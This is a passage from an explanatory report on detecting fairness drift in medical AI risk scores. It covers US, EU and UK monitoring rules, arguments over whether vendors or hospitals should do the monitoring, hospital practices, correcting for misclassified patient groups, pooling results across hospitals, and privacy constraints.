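| Inferred true positive rate falls | Patients whose scores are now just below the threshold | No, because it takes the scores' accuracy for granted |
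| Models agree less often | Expert reading of the disputed scans | No, because the other models may be the ones that are wrong |
| Gap measured with an unchecked surrogate | The surrogate's errors in each group | No |
| Gap that remains after correction with recent true labels from each group | Differences in the patients' mix of disease | Yes, if the interval allows for error in the correction and excludes gaps too small to matter |

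Even a gap in the last row does not prove unfairness until the hospital has compared similar patients, as the older clots among outpatients show. But the hospital can act without that proof. If a data feed has failed for one clinic, staff can pause the model there the same day, as the radiology department did with its scanner.

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm, because all of these signals except the surrogate can stay steady while the risk among one group's unflagged patients doubles. A hospital therefore needs to keep sampling charts at random from every group, including groups with no warning signs.

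## What do regulators require, and what do hospitals do?

As of December 2026, companies that sell medical AI in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain have a general duty to monitor their products after launch. The main device rules do not require them to report error rates by patient group at regular intervals, or specify how long to wait for outcomes before calculating those rates. The EU has passed stricter rules for AI, but they will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

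### United States

The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. By January 2026, it had authorized more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*). Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route often requires no clinical trial (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*).

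Before a device launches, the FDA considers whether it performs consistently across patient groups, but few of the results become public. Price cites a study of all 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024. Fewer than a third reported performance by sex, under a quarter reported it by age, and very few reported it by race or ethnicity. A hospital that buys one of these devices often has no baseline for measuring fairness drift.

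After launch, manufacturers must follow the FDA's quality management rules, which cover collecting feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products. They must also report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Sandalow and colleagues list bias among the problems manufacturers must monitor. But Price points out that worse performance in one group falls outside the regular reporting system. If software misses more cancers in Black patients than in White patients, each missed cancer can look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and the disparity becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups' miss rates.

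In particular cases, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already in use, under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Coleman and Pencina (2025) note in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that this power is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to use it much more widely. By September 2025, the FDA had about 2,500 fewer staff than in 2023, a drop of nearly 15%.

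A manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make agreed updates without a new FDA review. The plan must describe the changes, how the company will test them, and their benefits and risks. The plan would be a natural place to require a comparison of the old and new models in each patient group.

Some risk scores that hospitals use are not legally medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA indicated that tools for urgent decisions, or with complex and opaque algorithms, may not qualify for the exclusion. The agency revised its guidance again in 2026. The FDA's monitoring rules do not apply to excluded scores, so any checks are largely up to the hospital and its supplier.

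Civil rights law partly fills this gap. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act gave hospitals that receive federal funds until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The rule focused on a tool's inputs and did not require hospitals to compare error rates. A model can leave out race and still be less accurate for one racial group, as in the veterans' study. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) describes US federal requirements as being narrowed, which leaves more to the discretion of hospital leaders.

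Formal monitoring plans appear to be rare. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Such reviews usually rely on documents that the FDA publishes, which may omit some companies' plans. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that the vendor is monitoring for fairness gaps.

### The FDA's consultation and the ECRI contract

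In fall 2025, the FDA asked for comments, due December 1, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request created no new duties. Its topics included performance measures, sources of data after launch, and what should trigger a response (*FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, In Compliance Magazine). The agency acknowledged that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

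In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it also asked about monitoring after launch (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In October, the agency included AI in its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

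On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. He said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the framework and that it would measure performance over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has received its first such reports.

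The two projects would catch different failures. A reporting network depends on someone noticing a problem, so it suits a sudden fault better than a slowly widening gap in performance between patient groups. The evaluation framework could detect that gap, but only if participating hospitals collect outcomes for unflagged patients and record each patient's group.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, now in force, requires manufacturers to collect and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. This duty applies to devices in general, and the regulation has no standing requirement to report an AI model's error rates by race, sex or age.

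The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for medical AI are now as follows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
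| July 27, 2026 | Hospitals and vendors may use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions |
| August 1, 2027 | European Commission guidelines due on combining the AI Act with device rules |
| August 2, 2027 | Commission due to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law gives equal protection |
| September 2, 2027 | Guidance due on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
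| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires vendors to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. Vendors can build this into the monitoring they already do under device law, according to the European Commission's online guide, *Article 72*. The article has applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify medical devices as high-risk do not apply until 2028. From then on, hospitals will also have to monitor these systems according to the vendor's instructions.

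Article 72 does not mention patient groups or delayed outcomes. A separate article requires vendors to look for bias in the data they use to build and test a model, but that check will not reveal a gap between groups that opens after deployment. The monitoring guidance due in September 2027 could address both omissions. For example, vendors could use the template to state the follow-up window, the share of each group with labels, and the smallest gap they could detect.

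Many older models will be exempt from the new high-risk requirements. If a vendor has sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could give vendors a reason to avoid major updates, even if a model's gaps are widening.

The rules could change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

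### United Kingdom

Great Britain has had its own surveillance regulations for medical devices since June 16, 2025. They require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Like the EU's device rules, they cover devices in general and do not set a schedule for comparing an AI model's error rates between groups. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

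Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if regulators enforce monitoring and someone pays for it. Both conditions matter for fairness because much of the cost of monitoring comes from collecting enough labels from small patient groups.

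### Who should do the monitoring?

Hospitals want vendors to have the main responsibility for the AI tools they sell. The American Hospital Association (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organizations, told the FDA that vendors must be accountable for their tools' continuing integrity. Hospitals often can't see how a model works, which makes its flaws harder to find. The association proposed standards that would set performance measures, thresholds for further investigation, and rules on what vendors tell their customers. Requirements would range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk.

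The association also wants the FDA's incident reports to include AI-specific information, such as whether a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. This could help explain a fairness gap, but only after someone has detected it. The association opposes applying the standards to decision-support software that the law excludes from device regulation. If the FDA agreed, hospitals would avoid some paperwork, but patients would have less protection against unfair risk scores.

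Device makers argue that existing quality rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes submissions from two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and from the manufacturer Olympus. They point out that companies already have to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct problems, and they oppose a parallel system for AI. Olympus adds that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

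This is a reasonable argument against duplicate paperwork, and a company could compare patient groups under the existing rules. But logs and complaints are poor evidence of a fairness gap. A log can show that the software did not flag a scan, but not that the patient had cancer. Patients whose cancer the software missed may never know that software was involved, and so have no reason to complain about it.

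Coleman and Pencina would limit extra surveillance to devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. They call a device unpredictable if the same input can produce different outputs, either immediately or after the software has adapted to new data. Adaptive devices would undergo the manufacturer's original tests again at gradually longer intervals. Hospitals would collect data on errors and outcomes from the use of devices whose variability is built into their programming. Coleman and Pencina argue that a narrower system would cost less, which matters most to small hospitals.

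This is the wrong distinction for fairness, though. In the veterans' study, the surgical models that nobody updated always gave the same output for the same input, yet some of their fairness gaps widened. Repeating the original tests would not reveal this, because the results would be the same every time. Coleman and Pencina recognize that local patients affect performance and allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, but a predictable model might never get those tests.

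Price favors broader monitoring that would also collect examples of good performance, so that hospitals could learn from one another. A hospital where a model works equally well for all groups, for example, could help others find out what they are doing differently. Another reason for broader monitoring is that software can fail because of how people use it. In one study of incidents reported to the FDA, problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients as technical problems. But broader monitoring requires more data and staff, and Price identifies funding and data ownership as unresolved problems.

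All four positions are compatible with monitoring riskier devices more closely, and the main disagreement is over who pays and which devices to include. A sensible rule for fairness would select devices by the harm an error could cause, whether or not their outputs vary. It would also have to give duties to both vendors and hospitals, since vendors know the software and hospitals hold most of the outcome data.

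### What hospitals do

Many hospitals do not check their models for bias. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong and colleagues analyzed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These figures may have risen since, and they do not show how many hospitals repeat the bias check after launch or have enough labels to detect a gap between patient groups.

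Hospitals also differ in the resources they have for monitoring. The American Hospital Association warns that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients may lack the staff to oversee AI, and that many have not adopted it for this reason. Runquist writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance to detect inequity. Runquist proposes lighter requirements for small and safety-net hospitals, and offers a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample contract clauses. A contract is a good place to settle access to data. It could require the vendor to store every score, including those below the alert threshold, with the software version that produced it, and to announce updates in advance.

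Duke University's health system has one of the better-documented programs. Bedoya and colleagues described it in 2022, when its oversight committee was managing 52 models. Each model passes through four stages, and the committee reviews it before it moves from one to the next.

1. **Development.** The team builds the model and tests it on past records.
2. **Silent evaluation.** The model runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see its output.
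3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** Clinicians use the model in a limited setting while the team measures its effects.
4. **General deployment.** The model goes into wider use, with continued monitoring.

The silent stage is especially useful for fairness because, as with a held-out group, the model's alerts cannot affect the labels. Its results can serve as a baseline for detecting fairness drift. But for a model that predicts cancer over several years, the silent stage would end long before most labels arrived.

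Finding a fairness gap is of little use if nobody can act on it. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide before launch who may override a device, who may suspend it across a unit, and who may approve its return. A hospital also has to decide what to do about a fairness gap while it waits for better evidence. For example, it might have a second clinician read the scans of patients in the affected group.

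### When nobody recorded the patient's group

A hospital cannot compare groups if it does not know which patients belong to them. Race and language are often missing, recorded late, or guessed by staff, and the CHARTwatch study had no reliable data on either. Leaving out patients with missing data can bias the comparison, because those patients may also have less contact with the hospital and fewer labels.

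The best remedy is to ask patients how they identify and which language they prefer. When that is impractical, analysts sometimes estimate race from a patient's surname and address. The usual calculation is

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 60% of people with a patient's surname belong to Group B and the rest to Group A. The odds that the patient belongs to Group B are then 1.5 to 1. If members of Group B are half as likely as members of Group A to live in the patient's area, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%. This calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. It can't be used for groups that share surnames and neighborhoods, such as women and men.

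Errors in estimating which group patients belong to usually make a gap between groups look smaller. For example, if a model catches 80% of cases in Group A and 60% in Group B, and the hospital estimates which group each patient with the condition belongs to, the measured gap will usually be less than 20 percentage points.

| | Estimated to be in Group A | Estimated to be in Group B |
|---|---|---|
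| Cases really in Group A | 950 | 20 |
| Cases really in Group B | 50 | 80 |
| Share estimated correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Measured true positive rate | 79% | 64% |

The measured gap is 15 points instead of 20. If the errors in group membership are unrelated to the model's performance within each real group, then

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × real gap,

where *a* and *b* are the shares estimated correctly. Here, *a* + *b* − 1 is 0.75, and dividing 15 by 0.75 gives the real gap of 20 points. A hospital could estimate *a* and *b* by asking a random sample of patients with the condition how they identify.

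The correction fails if the patients whom the method misclassifies differ from the rest of their group. Suppose the model catches 76% of the 50 Group B cases misplaced in Group A, but only 50% of the 80 placed correctly. The model still catches 60% of Group B cases overall, but the measured gap is now 24 points, and the correction would increase it to 32. This could happen if the misclassified patients live in richer areas and have more complete medical records.

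These estimates are therefore better for finding possible gaps than for measuring them precisely. They are also unreliable for individual patients, so a hospital should keep them out of the medical record.

### Pooling results across hospitals

A hospital that has too few cases in a small group can pool its results with other hospitals. Testing for a ten-point gap requires 179 such cases. The hospital in the earlier example, with 40 a year, would need about four and a half years to collect them, while five hospitals like it would together need about 11 months.

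Coleman and Pencina propose a shared registry for hospitals that use the same device. Software at each hospital would convert the relevant records into anonymous summaries. The registry would compare the summaries and alert the hospitals, the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the FDA. Coalitions of hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies would run it day to day. Participation would be voluntary, so the system would require little enforcement, but hospitals with few staff may not join, and evidence about their patients is among the scarcest.

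Pooled totals can also mislead if hospitals differ. In this invented example, the model works equally well for both groups within each hospital.

| | Group A: cases caught | Group B: cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hospital Y | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both hospitals | 87 of 100 (87%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |

The model does miss more Group B patients, but the 24-point gap arises because most of them go to Hospital Y. The remedy is to find out what is wrong there, perhaps an old scanner. A registry that received only the combined totals would not show that the gap comes from Hospital Y.

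Hospitals also have to use the same label and follow-up window. Pooling cannot correct a bias that all the hospitals share, such as rarely testing unflagged patients in Group B.

### What privacy law allows

Detailed comparisons require sensitive information. In the United States, a registry has to comply with the health privacy law HIPAA, so Coleman and Pencina would share only summaries. But a summary that covers very few people can still identify someone, such as the only Black patient with a rare cancer at a small clinic. Combining small groups protects patients' privacy but hides the differences that the registry is meant to find.

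In the EU, the 2026 amendment gives hospitals and vendors an explicit legal basis for using data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in AI systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. This basis is available now, but hospitals are not required to use it. It comes with several conditions, some of which are awkward for monitoring that continues for years.

| Condition | Effect on monitoring |
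|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough | Easy to meet, because synthetic patients cannot show whom the model is missing now |
| Strict security and control of access, with reasons on record | Adds work, mainly for small hospitals |
| No access for other parties | Prevents a hospital from sending patients' ethnicity to a vendor or registry on this legal basis |
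| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Makes it harder to check whether a gap returns |

The last condition conflicts with long label delays. If missed cancers take two years to appear, the hospital needs to keep each patient's ethnicity data for more than two years to link them to the outcome. If it corrects a gap and deletes the data, it will have to collect them again to check whether the correction lasted. A hospital that already records ethnicity for patient care may have another legal basis for keeping it, so its data protection staff should settle the question before monitoring begins.

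Within these limits, each hospital can do the calculation itself and send the registry only counts, such as the number of flagged and missed cases in each group. The registry can then combine the counts without receiving any patient's record. This protects privacy but does not reduce local work much, because each hospital still has to obtain the outcomes, weight them for missing labels and record patients' groups correctly.
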